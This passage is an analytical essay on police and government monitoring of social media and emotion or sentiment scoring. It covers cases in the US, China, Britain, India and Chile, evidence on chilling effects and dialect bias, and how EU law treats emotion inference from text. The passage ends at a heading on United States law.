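The US Postal Inspection Service, the Postal Service's law enforcement arm, ran an Internet Covert Operations Program. In March 2021 the programme issued a bulletin about protests planned for 20 March. Yahoo News obtained the bulletin and reported that it covered right-wing accounts on Parler and Telegram. One person had called the day an opportunity to "fight" and another a chance to "do serious damage". But the programme acknowledged in the bulletin that no intelligence suggested "the legitimacy of these threats", according to Linn's Stamp News.

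The USPS Office of Inspector General's audit *U.S. Postal Inspection Service's Online Analytical Support Activities* (2022) describes the tool as a keyword monitor and does not mention emotion scoring. From February to April 2021, one of the tool's ten search profiles included terms such as "protest", "attack" and "destroy", but no terms related to the mail. The programme's manager had deliberately left out postal terms so that analysts could find threats of any kind and then check whether they were connected to the mail.

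The auditors reviewed 70 threat reports that weren't part of specific investigations. They found no stated connection to the mail in 18, and 17 of those were about protests. Protest was still a small part of the programme, and more than half of its assignments were about drugs and stolen mail. The Postal Inspection Service rejected the audit's main conclusion and said it had acted within its authority, as Bloomberg Law's *Postal Service Social Media Tracking Tests Crime Unit's Power* reported.

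### Dataminr and the Gaza protests

Dataminr alerts clients to breaking events, drawing largely on posts from X. The company advertises its use of artificial intelligence, but insiders told The Intercept (2020) that its surveillance work relied mainly on human analysts running keyword searches. There is no public evidence that its police alerts depend on an emotion score.

Between October 2023 and April 2024, Dataminr sent the Los Angeles police email alerts about more than 50 protests, including at least a dozen before they took place. The Intercept (2025) obtained the emails, many of which concerned demonstrations about Gaza. One came directly from a Dataminr employee, who told officers about a protest planned outside the Israeli consulate. It is unclear whether any of these messages changed the police's plans.

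Dataminr also forwarded tweets by Taylor Swift fans who were furious with Ticketmaster, under the heading "L.A. Threats and Disruptions". The warning would have been useless even if an emotion model had correctly labelled the tweets as angry.

The Intercept (2023) found that Dataminr sent the US Marshals Service alerts about abortion-rights protests in 2022. According to the Brennan Center, Los Angeles police tested another product, ABTShield, which collected millions of tweets in the autumn of 2020, many about protests for police reform.

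Some tools sold to police score sentiment. Vice describes one, Babel X, that can show sentiment on a heat map over days, weeks or months. But evidence that a force bought such a product doesn't prove that its officers used the map, and the Brennan Center gives a similar caution about its own list of police purchases.

### Opponents of data centres

Fusion centres are offices where local, state and federal agencies share information about threats. In December 2025, the centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department warned in a bulletin that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026) published the bulletin in June. The bulletin included a Facebook meme about feeling morally obliged to sabotage data centres, and a blog post calling for a "Butlerian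 Jihad", a revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*.

The Intercept's account names no monitoring software, so nothing suggests that an emotion model selected the posts. The analysts acknowledged that they had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area. They also reported online talk of arson and explosives, which police could reasonably want to follow up.

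The weakest part is the list of warning signs, which includes calls for boycotts and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". Seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre near their home, according to a Gallup poll cited by The Intercept. If residents complain wherever a company plans a data centre, police can't use those complaints to work out which site faces an attack.

A police spokesperson, Sergeant Eric Gripp, said such assessments provide "situational awareness" and don't treat lawful speech as criminal. A report carried by ArcaMax said the section on data centres took up only about three of the bulletin's 13 pages. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the centre shared the bulletin with other law enforcement agencies, whose officers may remember the word "extremists" better than the caveats. 404 Media reported that other fusion centres have circulated similar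 warnings about people who oppose Flock's licence plate cameras.

### China's public-opinion industry

Sentiment scoring is much more explicit in China, where public bodies buy it from a large commercial industry. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, explains that the Communist Party regards unmanaged public anger as a threat to its rule. A 2016 directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents". Officials who let an incident escalate may damage their careers, so hospitals, courts, universities and tax offices buy monitoring services, as do police and propaganda departments.

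ChinaFile's *Message Control* analyses about 3,100 procurement notices and related documents from 2007 to 2020. They show what officials wanted to buy. One agency listed five triggers for an early warning:

- a large number of reposts
- sensitive keywords
- posts by influential people
- activity on websites where incidents often begin
- anniversaries of events such as the Tiananmen Square massacre.

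None of these requires an emotion score. The traffic police in Lanzhou came closer, asking for software that would recognise negative posts and automatically bury them under replies and upvoted comments. Other buyers wanted to monitor people rather than topics. The disease control centre in Tianjin, for example, wanted to watch "5,000 sensitive Weibo accounts".

A Beijing propaganda department demanded that early warnings be at least 80% accurate. How strict this is depends on what the department counts. If four in five warnings must prove correct, the standard is hard to meet. But if the department measures accuracy over all days, and incidents occur on one day in twenty, a system that never gives a warning would be 95% accurate.

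China Media Project (2022) studied 20 patent applications from CETC, a state-owned military electronics group. The designs include displays of how internet users feel about a "hot topic" and a system that identifies and tracks "key netizens". In a related application, the developers argue that a badly handled incident could arouse negative emotions and then harmful behaviour. It is unclear how widely the authorities use any of these designs.

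Newer systems use language models. The monitoring company GoLaxy says DeepSeek's models have made its product more effective, but Ohlberg reports this only as the company's claim. The China Media Project published a prompt for having a language model sort articles by subject, not emotion, for public-opinion monitoring.

China's language models still perform poorly in the country's minority languages. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) describes a state laboratory in Beijing that builds models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and researches sentiment analysis of text, pictures, emoticons and videos. The laboratory says the work is necessary for "national stability and ethnic unity". More accurate models could put Uyghurs and Tibetans, whom the state already monitors closely, in greater danger.

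Officials use monitoring for more than censorship. The doctor Li Wenliang died of COVID-19 in February 2020, after police had punished him for warning about the virus. A company called Warming High-Tech then reported to central authorities on the public's "grief and indignation". According to ChinaFile, the company advised them to increase support for affected regions, respond to people's demands, and find and shut down rumours from "foreign forces".

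Chinese censors may also care less about anger than about whether people will gather. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Censors often left up harsh criticism of officials but tended to remove posts about events that could bring people together in the streets, even when those posts supported the government. The study predates Xi Jinping's tighter controls, but companies still sell services that follow this pattern. Ong, in *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance*, describes firms that let some discussion continue while heading off "online mass incidents" before they reach the streets.

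### Britain, India and Chile

For more than a decade, British police have run teams to monitor social media. In 2013, Umut Ertogral of the Metropolitan Police told a conference that 17 officers in a domestic extremism unit watched social media around the clock, and compared their work to how companies track their brands. The comparison suggests that police were interested in opinion, but it doesn't establish that they used software to score emotions. After anti-immigrant riots in 2024, inspectors criticised the police for weak social media intelligence. The Home Office then planned a national team, which British newspapers described in July 2025 as monitoring anti-migrant sentiment.

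A separate government unit, the Counter Disinformation Unit, followed online discussion of COVID-19. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, published records in *Ministry of Truth* (2023) showing that government monitoring had picked up criticism of pandemic policy by the Conservative MP David Davis and the Green MP Caroline Lucas. The government said the unit tracked narratives and trends, not individuals. Both descriptions can be true, because an analyst who reports on a narrative usually quotes the people promoting it.

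In India's best-documented case, a state-owned company invited bids in 2018 for a Social Media Communication Hub on behalf of the information ministry. The tender asked for sentiment analysis and a "360-degree view" of people who were creating a stir online. Mahua Moitra, an opposition politician, challenged the plan in the Supreme Court, where a judge compared it to a surveillance state. The government withdrew it that August. The case shows that India sought a system linking public mood to personal profiles, but it provides no evidence about how such a system works in practice.

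Chile's government gave prosecutors an analysis of social media after mass protests over inequality began in October 2019. The analysis covered about 60 million comments from nearly five million accounts and listed K-pop fans among the groups influencing the discussion. According to press accounts, it examined topics and networks rather than scoring emotion. People who post a great deal about protests, as K-pop fans may well have done, are not necessarily organising them.

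### Whether online anger predicts unrest

A monitoring system might try to detect anger, predict whether people will gather, or predict whether a gathering will turn violent. Researchers have had the most success predicting gatherings, mainly from signs other than anger.

The most demanding test took place in Latin America, where EMBERS, a system funded by the research agency of the US intelligence services, began forecasting civil unrest in ten countries in November 2012. It used tweets, news, blogs and economic data, and one of its methods looked for announcements of future protests. An independent organisation compared its forecasts with later news reports, so the developers couldn't adjust them afterwards. *"Beating the News" with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 70% of the forecasts matched an event, and that the system anticipated about 80% of the events,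 on average about nine days ahead. These are good results, but protests were common in the region, and the test doesn't show how much emotion detection contributed.

Studies of single platforms have found similar results. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, analysed 13.2 billion Weibo posts and found that posts about protests helped to predict specific events. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues (2015), in *Online Social Networks and Offline Protest*, examined almost 14 million tweets from 16 countries during the Arab Spring. When users converged on the same hashtags, more protests tended to follow the next day. Both studies measured people discussing or coordinating protest, which they can do without being angry.

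The closest evidence on feeling and violence comes from the 2015 Baltimore protests. Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues (2018), in *Moralization in Social Networks and the Emergence of Violence during Protests*, used a neural network to identify tweets containing moral language. These tweets were more common on days with violence, and their hourly number predicted later arrests. But moral language isn't the same as anger, and arrests reflect police decisions as well as protesters' behaviour. A result from one city also doesn't provide the false alarm rate a police force would need.

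Software can be useful once disorder has started. In *Can We Predict a Riot?*, Alsaedi, Burnap and Rana (2017) tested a detection system on 1.6 million tweets from the 2011 riots in England. It often picked up incidents before the police received a report, in one case by more than an hour. Despite the title, the system mainly detected events already under way.

Forecasting violence is harder because violence is rare. Chenoweth and Pressman (2020) counted 7,305 US protest events during that summer's movement for racial justice, and 96.3% involved no property damage or police injuries. Suppose a system gives warnings for 80% of the events that do turn out badly, and wrongly for 20% of the rest. These error rates are invented, but they would be respectable. For 1,000 protests, the results would be:

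| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage or police injuries | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Neither | 193 | 770 | 963 |
| Total | 223 | 777 | 1,000 |

Only about one warning in seven would be correct. Police acting on a warning can also change the outcome. A false warning will look correct if officers arrive in riot gear and clashes follow, and a true one will look false if they keep the peace.

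Dialect bias could add to the false warnings. As in the earlier disaster example, a model like SpanEmo labels more posts as angry when more of them are in African American English, even if people are equally angry. A police force that set the same alarm level for every protest would get more false warnings about protests where many people write in the dialect. No study seems to have measured this effect on posts about real protests.

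### The case for early warning

Police argue that early warning protects protesters as well as everyone else. If officers know that an armed group plans to confront a march, they can keep the two apart. If they know how many people are coming, they can close roads and arrange ambulances. A force with no information may also overreact because it prepares for the worst.

The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 is the best example in their favour. Two weeks earlier, a lieutenant in the D.C. Metropolitan Police Department wrote to Dataminr, accepting that the company could not send alerts about plans for lawful demonstrations but worrying about "armed protests" and people bringing guns to the city. A Senate committee report, *Planned in Plain Sight* (2023), later found that federal agencies had received many online warnings and failed to act on them properly.

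The useful warnings were about weapons, targets and plans rather than the general mood. Agencies already had many of these warnings, so a sentiment score would not have given them what they lacked. The lieutenant's request is a good model for a narrower search because it was limited to a specific danger and excluded ordinary protest.

The Georgetown Free Speech Project's *Biden administration releases unredacted DHS dossiers on Oregon BLM Protesters* (2022) describes dossiers that the Department of Homeland Security compiled on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland in 2020. The department's inspector general found that criticism of its work that summer left some staff reluctant to report threats before 6 January. Monitoring lawful protest too broadly can therefore make an agency worse at handling real threats later.

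### Who is watched most

The American records contain more cases involving Black activists, Muslims and left-leaning protesters than any other groups. Only the Boston records allow a rough count. Two-thirds of the alerts in them came from a category that was aimed at Islamist extremism but also flagged ordinary Muslims. The Oregon and Portland cases both involved Black Lives Matter, and the Los Angeles emails were about Gaza.

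Monitoring nevertheless extends across the political spectrum. The Postal Service followed right-wing accounts, and Washington's police asked about armed groups before a rally for Donald Trump. Philadelphia's bulletin covered white supremacists as well as anarchists. Opposition to data centres comes from both parties' voters. British officials recorded criticism from a Conservative and a Green. Who attracts attention depends partly on who holds power, but also on the current issue and the search terms a vendor suggests.

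These cases can't show how much of all monitoring targeted each group. Civil liberties groups and journalists obtained most of the records, and they often asked about Black Lives Matter or Gaza. Police may have watched other movements just as closely without anyone requesting the files. A fair comparison would need complete lists of search terms, the number of alerts each term produced, and the threats that officers confirmed.

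## What monitoring does to the people who are monitored

Most people whose posts an agency collects never find out. Monitoring can still affect them, because people who expect to be watched may stop saying things they have a right to say. Researchers have measured this chilling effect better than any other harm from monitoring, but nearly all their studies examine surveillance in general rather than emotion scoring.

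### Self-censorship

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed how widely the agency monitored internet use. This created a natural experiment by changing what people knew about surveillance on a known date. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects such as terrorist groups and their methods. Views fell by nearly 30%, according to Citizen Lab's summary of the research, also titled *Chilling Effects* (2016). Views of "safer" articles about US security forces fell much less, according to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News, so a general decline in Wikipedia use can't explain the whole drop.

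The same story mentions an earlier study in which Google searches for sensitive terms fell by only 5%. Some people may also have moved their searches elsewhere, since traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose from the same month. All of these figures concern reading and searching, and monitoring may affect posting differently.

Experiments can isolate the effect of feeling watched because researchers choose at random whom to remind of surveillance. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where government agencies monitor the social media accounts of journalists, dissidents and minorities. Karpa told some participants that the government might be able to see what they did online, which lowered the response rate on politically sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The drop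 was 6.1 points among people who regularly used foreign media and 0.9 points among everyone else, perhaps because the first group knew better which topics were risky. Telling other participants that encryption protected their answers had no detectable effect, so reassurance may not easily reduce the fear of being watched.

In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues ran a longer experiment in a democracy. Over six weeks, 827 people in German-speaking Switzerland received up to 19 prompts, each containing a notification and a news article. About 70% of the prompts, chosen at random, mentioned the tracking of people's online data, while the rest covered the same topics without mentioning it. For example, one article described new abortion bans in US states, and its tracking version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared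 how the data might be used.

After reading about tracking, participants rated their comfort with sharing an opinion 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable disclosing personal information fell by 23%, which would take a group from 50% comfortable to about 44%. These effects are small, but they came from a small increase in participants' sense of being watched, which averaged 3.69 out of 5 without the tracking articles and 3.77 with them. An official visit, or news of one, would probably frighten people far more.

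It is less clear whether the effect lasts. Participants who by chance received more of the tracking articles were not consistently less comfortable overall. But most participants received similar numbers, so the comparison could easily have missed a lasting effect.

Festic and colleagues also summarise earlier research, some of which found no chilling effect. After Germany introduced a law against online hate speech, the number and tone of comments on ten public Facebook pages showed no sign of self-censorship. In Hong Kong, researchers surveyed 504 people before and after a national security law took effect and found no direct effect on political expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by managing their privacy more carefully and became more politically engaged.

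None of these results compares an ethnic or religious minority with a majority. In the Swiss experiment, women were 0.36 points less comfortable than men with sharing opinions, and older and less educated people were also less comfortable. The tracking articles did not have a clearly larger effect on any of these groups. Other research uses "minority" to mean people with an unpopular opinion. In a US experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, described by Reason (2016), people who thought few others shared their view were less likely to comment online. So were people who believed they were in the majority and considered government surveillance necessary, which suggests supporting surveillance does not protect people from its effects.

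Immigrants risk more than most of the people in these experiments, because they could lose their visas over a post. In October 2025, three unions sued the US government, alleging that it uses AI to monitor the online speech of every visa holder, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The unions also surveyed their members. One, the United Auto Workers, which represents many graduate students, reported that most respondents who knew about the monitoring had changed what they did on social media, and that the share was higher among noncitizens.

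This survey evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence. The unions needed to show harm for their case, and frightened members had more reason to respond. Calvert notes in *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (2025) that people may censor themselves for fear of losing a job, being shunned or facing violence, as well as for fear of legal sanctions. A survey can't easily separate out the self-censorship caused by government monitoring.

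### What people think of emotion inference

Many of the 13 people whom Andalibi and Buss interviewed said that if they knew a platform was inferring their emotions, they would post less, post more vaguely or leave. One expected to delete their account, and another who would post more vaguely said they might also try to game the algorithm. Andalibi and Buss caution that people may not do what they predict, and several participants had already decided that the benefits of social media outweighed their worries about privacy.

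If people wrote more vaguely, emotion scores would become less accurate, and a map of public mood would partly reflect how safe people felt posting. Leaving social media would harm some people more than others. Andalibi and Buss point out that marginalised people may depend on online communities for support they can't find elsewhere.

Participants also worried about the records these systems keep. One imagined a system storing an emotion that a person had never expressed, and people in the year 2200 treating it as fact. A writer can delete or explain a post, but usually can't see or correct the emotion that an agency has attached to it.

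Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Data Subjects’ Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions* (2021), asked how people would feel if a platform used such inferences to support their wellbeing. They appear to have used the same 13 interviews, so the results are not independent confirmation. Most participants disliked the idea. They doubted that an algorithm could care about them and suspected that a company would use their distress to sell them something. One participant, who had been suicidal, said that being shown a hotline number automatically had not seemed very effective.

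A minority of interviewees saw benefits, mostly for other people. They thought emotion inference could support mental health research, help people who had no family to turn to, and prevent suicides or attacks. One participant suggested that closer monitoring of posts might reduce school shootings. Even those who favoured research wanted the people studied to know about it and consent.

*Feeling unheard* (2025), a summary from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes a survey of nearly 600 people in the United States about 11 uses of emotion recognition, including social media and border control. Comfort was low for all of them, and highest for health care. The summary is inconsistent about race. It first lists minorities among the less comfortable groups, but later reports that people of colour were more comfortable than White people in most settings, except public spaces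 and job interviews. The second statement is more specific and probably more reliable. If so, researchers can't assume that minority groups will always object more strongly.

### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014, Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched an app that tested many of these attitudes. Anyone could sign up to Samaritans Radar, which scanned the public tweets of every account the subscriber followed. It emailed the subscriber when it found phrases such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to". The app was meant to alert people to a friend's cry for help that they might otherwise miss in a busy feed.

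The app didn't notify people when someone signed up for alerts about them. Many of the strongest objections came from people with mental health problems, the group the charity wanted to help. They pointed out that a follower could be a stalker or an abusive former partner, who could sign up and learn when they were most vulnerable. Some said they would stop talking about their mental health on Twitter or make their accounts private.

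Samaritans replied that the tweets were already public and that the app only made them harder to overlook. This was true but didn't answer the objection, because an alert that picks out someone's worst moment and sends it to a person they didn't choose is different from a tweet that anyone could find. The charity added an opt-out for individuals, but they had to know about the app and contact the charity to use it. More than a thousand people signed a petition against the app. Samaritans suspended it nine days after launch and closed it permanently in 2015.

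The app matched phrases, so it would presumably have flagged jokes and song lyrics too. Greater accuracy would have spared subscribers some false alarms, but it would have made the alerts even more useful to a stalker. Requiring consent would have dealt with the problem more directly. If people could have chosen two or three friends to receive alerts about their own tweets, the charity could have kept the benefit that some of the interviewees described.

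### Visits, refusals and investigations

Officials and companies have also acted against people over their posts. In most documented cases, however, a person judged the post, and there is no public evidence that an emotion score was involved.

In January 2012, US border officers in Los Angeles refused entry to Leigh Van Bryan, a British tourist who had tweeted about going to "destroy America". Van Bryan explained that "destroy" was British slang for partying, but the officers took the tweet literally, held him and a friend overnight and sent them home.

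A case in Quebec came closer to emotion detection. In 2009, Nathalie Blanchard, on long-term sick leave for depression, lost her monthly benefits from the insurer Manulife. Blanchard said the company had pointed to Facebook photos of her enjoying herself at a party and on holiday. Manulife said it would not end a valid claim solely because of information on sites like Facebook. If Blanchard's account is right, someone at the company inferred a lasting emotional state from a few happy pictures. Using a sentiment model would risk repeating that mistake on a much larger scale.

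People can also suffer for what others post. Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) warns that when an agency flags one person, it may begin to examine their friends and relatives. In 2019, border officers in Boston refused entry to Ismail Ajjawi, a Palestinian student on his way to Harvard. Ajjawi said an officer searched his phone and laptop, found political posts by his friends, and questioned him about them. Customs and Border Protection said only that it had found information during the inspection that made him inadmissible. It let him in about ten days later.

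Since 2025, the US government has acted against more people over their speech. The State Department's "Catch and Revoke" initiative targeted the visas of students it considered "pro-Hamas", a label for a political position, not an emotion. According to the unions' complaint, a group of Homeland Security analysts called the "Tiger Team" compiled records on people who had spoken out. In a separate trial in July 2025, a senior official testified that most of the names the analysts reviewed came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel. That October, the State Department announced that it had revoked six foreigners' visas over comments about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. A senior official had earlier invited the public to report such comments.

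ICE has used subpoenas to demand that social media companies identify its critics. Reddit objected that its users were engaged in protected speech, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The government had also used grand jury subpoenas but filed no charges in these cases. The summary doesn't mention emotion scores. ICE had asked for sentiment ratings, but nothing published shows that these ratings helped select the accounts or led to the visit to Paigelynn Gonyea.

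In Facebook's suicide prevention programme, by contrast, screening for distress does lead to visits from emergency services. Roemmich and Andalibi describe how models flag users who seem at risk of imminent harm. Facebook suggests a hotline or a chat with a crisis worker, and a human reviewer decides whether to ask the police to check on the person. In November 2018, the company said it had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people over the previous year. The models estimate suicide risk rather than assign an emotion, but they use similar signs in the text.

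Some of those visits may have saved lives, but Roemmich and Andalibi are concerned about sending police to people in a mental health crisis, especially people from racial and ethnic minorities. If a model flagged a group too often, its members would get more unwanted police visits, and they would get less help if it missed their distress, as models have done with sadness in African American English.

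### Linking a biased score to a worse decision

To show the full harm of dialect bias, a study would have to trace a biased emotion score to a decision that left one group worse off. It is unclear whether anyone has done this at a real agency. Dorn and colleagues measured the bias in scores, but not what anyone did with them. Hofmann and colleagues showed that dialect could change decisions, but language models made those decisions in invented trials. The border and visa cases are real, but apparently didn't involve a score.

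A biased score doesn't always produce a biased decision, since a reviewer may discard the false flags. But a reviewer may also trust the score because it looks objective.

In health care, researchers have traced the whole path from risk scores to decisions to their effects on patients. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the risk scores that a hospital used to choose patients for extra help, along with the patients' health records. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers could calculate this because they had the scores, the resulting decisions and an independent measure of need.

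A similar study of threat monitoring would need the score for each post, a record of what officials did, and a judgement of the post by people who didn't know its score. If an agency wouldn't release the scores, researchers could compare how often its visits to different groups uncovered real threats. Suppose one visit in 50 to speakers of African American English did so, compared with one in 20 for everyone else. This would suggest that the agency was visiting the first group on weaker grounds, although differences in how clearly people express threats could also affect the figures.

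### Whether better accuracy would remove the harm

Some people think developers should retrain the classifier until it works equally well across dialects. Others reply that a more accurate tool would only help agencies watch minorities more effectively.

The people who would be monitored also disagree about whether they want emotion detection to be accurate. Grill and Andalibi (2022), in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, return to what appear to be the same 13 interviews. One participant was more comfortable with inaccurate inference: "But if it is accurate, then that feels bizarre." Another generally preferred the platform to get it right, and worried that an algorithm might take a sarcastic post about a child as evidence of bad parenting. A third feared that people who trusted an accurate system would begin to feel whatever it predicted, especially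 when young. People who expect to be misunderstood therefore have reason to want accuracy, even though those who value being hard to interpret have reason to fear it.

The case for better classifiers assumes that an agency is looking for something it has good reason to act on. Suppose a neighbourhood writes 10,000 posts about an immigration raid, and 3,000 of them express lawful anger at the agency. An agency flags angry posts, first with a model that finds 80% of the anger and wrongly flags 60% of the other posts, then with a perfect one:

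| | Flawed model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Angry posts flagged | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Other posts flagged | 4,200 | 0 |
| Total flagged | 6,600 | 3,000 |

The perfect model helps the writers of the 4,200 posts that contained no anger. But it also flags 600 more posts by critics, and none of the 3,000 posts it flags is a threat. If the agency were looking for threats of violence, a perfect model would spare every harmless writer, and few people would object. The case for accuracy is therefore much stronger when the model is used to detect dangerous plans than when it is used to detect feelings.

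It also assumes that the agency monitors different groups equally. If two neighbourhoods each wrote 3,000 angry posts, and the agency collected 90% of the posts from one and 10% from the other, a perfect model would flag 2,700 posts in the first and 300 in the second. The agency would reduce that gap by choosing keywords and places more fairly, but not by using a better classifier.

An agency might also respond to fewer errors by monitoring more people, which could leave almost as many harmless posts in its files as before. In the earlier example of a million posts containing 100 threats, a model with a false positive rate of 1% produced about 10,000 flags. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,090. With the same staff workload, the agency could then scan more than nine million posts, and would flag about 9,300 harmless ones. If threats were equally common in the additional posts,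 it would also find over 800 threats instead of 90, making each flag far more useful.

The case against relying on accuracy rests on two assumptions. The first is that errors offer some protection, because an agency that can't identify its critics can't easily punish them. That is true for a critic whose anger the software misses, but not for the tourist whose joke sounds like a threat. The second is that the agency will use the results against the people it monitors. This fear is reasonable when the agency has asked for a count of negative posts about itself, but much less so when a relief agency wants to know which district needs water. In that case, missing one community's distress could leave people without help.

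The two arguments therefore concern different harms, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) accepts that the tools have improved but still makes the second argument. The advocacy group sees the danger in the scope, scale and speed of monitoring, and wants Congress to bar police forces that receive federal money from using AI to analyse sentiment across whole populations.

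Such a ban would leave relief and health agencies free to map distress, and police could still investigate a particular threat. But the group overstates how much police rely on sentiment analysis. It cites the Postal Service's monitoring of protests as an example, although auditors described the tool as a keyword monitor. Police in Boston and Oregon also found lawful speech through keyword searches, which a ban on sentiment analysis alone would not have stopped.

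## What the law allows and forbids

Suppose a city police force collects public posts during a blackout and scores each one for anger. It averages the scores by district to map public mood. It also charts the scores of one resident, who wrote, "The power is out again and nobody is coming." The force could probably make the map lawfully in both the European Union and the United States. The chart is harder to defend in both places. EU law restricts what the force may do with information about a person, even if nothing happens to that person. US courts mostly ask whether the government has punished or threatened someone for speaking.

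### Text and the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, has special rules for emotion recognition, but they cover only systems that infer the "emotions or intentions of natural persons on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data come from a person's body or physical behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The words of a post are not biometric data, so software that scores the resident's post is not an emotion recognition system under the Act.

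The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, confirm this reading. In their examples, the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education covers software that infers emotion from the way someone types, but not software that infers it from written text to determine an article's tone. If the resident complained in a video instead, the emotion recognition rules would apply if the force scored the sound of the resident's voice, but not if it scored a transcript. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the definition itself is hard to read any other way.

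This boundary fits poorly with the reasons for the rules. EU legislators worried that emotion recognition is unreliable and that people express emotions differently across cultures. Both concerns apply to text, as the errors on African American English show. People can't control how a model interprets their words, which weakens the argument that text should be treated differently because it is more deliberate than facial expressions.

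Other parts of the Act depend on what the system is for, not on whether it analyses faces or words:

| Use | Position under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping average anger in written posts | No emotion recognition duties | – |
| Using such scores to prioritise the dispatch of emergency services | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Scoring anger from faces or voices in posted videos | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
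| Profiling someone from written posts during a criminal investigation | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing the security risk posed by someone who wants to enter the EU | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Social scoring that leads to unfair treatment | Banned | 2 February 2025 |

Developers and users of high-risk systems have extra duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Legislators postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market by December 2027 is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that bought a profiling tool in late 2027 could use it for more than two years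 before the duties applied. The amendments that postponed the duties also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but they did not ban inferring emotion from text.

The ban on social scoring is the existing rule most likely to affect the resident's chart. It covers rating people over time by their social behaviour or inferred personal characteristics, if the rating leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in an unrelated context. The European Commission gives the example of a welfare agency that uses people's behaviour on social platforms, among other things, to estimate whether they are committing fraud. Singling someone out for extra inspections can count as bad treatment. The ban can still apply if another organisation produced the score or a human also reviewed the case, as long as the score played a sufficiently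 important role.

If the police gave the resident's anger scores to a benefits office, and the office used them to choose whom to investigate, both agencies would be at serious risk of breaking this rule. If a post threatened a power company's staff, using it to investigate that threat would be much easier to justify, because the Act leaves room for lawful evaluations with a specific purpose. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and governments may try to interpret that exemption broadly.

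### Why a public post is still personal data

A system that the AI Act permits may still be unlawful under data protection law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, even if that person has published it. A username is usually enough to make someone identifiable. In a 2017 case about an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. By the same reasoning, an anger score attached to an account is information about the account's owner, even if the score is wrong.

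Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis. Relief agencies would normally rely on a public task set out in law, because they can't ask thousands of strangers for consent. They must also collect only the data they need, keep it no longer than necessary and, with some exceptions, tell people they are processing it. The police follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, which requires them to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible. Under that rule, "wrote this post at 9 p.m." would count as a fact and "angry" as an assessment, though the directive doesn't mention emotion scores.

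Stricter rules protect information that reveals someone's health, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation or ethnic origin. Anger alone is not in these categories, but a record of anger at every immigration raid may reveal a political opinion, and months of sadness scores may be used to infer depression. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that the stricter rules can apply even to information that reveals such facts only indirectly, as a spouse's name may reveal someone's sexual orientation. A stored estimate of how much a person uses African American English, or an equivalent dialect in Europe, could therefore count as information about ethnic origin.

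An agency might rely on the GDPR exception that allows the use of sensitive data people have "manifestly made public". The exception fits best when someone has stated the fact openly, for example by writing "I have depression" on a public page. Complaining about sleeping badly does not publish a diagnosis. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not authorise Facebook to use other data about it. No EU court appears to have decided whether the exception covers an emotion inferred from a public post, but the ruling makes it risky for an agency to assume that it does.

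Hiring a contractor to produce the scores wouldn't remove these duties. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can count as an automated decision, which the GDPR restricts, if another organisation relies heavily on the score. The same restriction could apply to a monitoring company that labelled someone a threat, although the police would be covered by a separate directive.

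The map of average anger is easier to defend because the agency can delete the individual scores as soon as it has calculated the averages. If nobody can trace an average back to a person, data protection law no longer covers it. But the agency still needs a legal basis to collect and score the posts, and an average of a dozen posts from a small town may not be anonymous.

### Reading public posts in the United States

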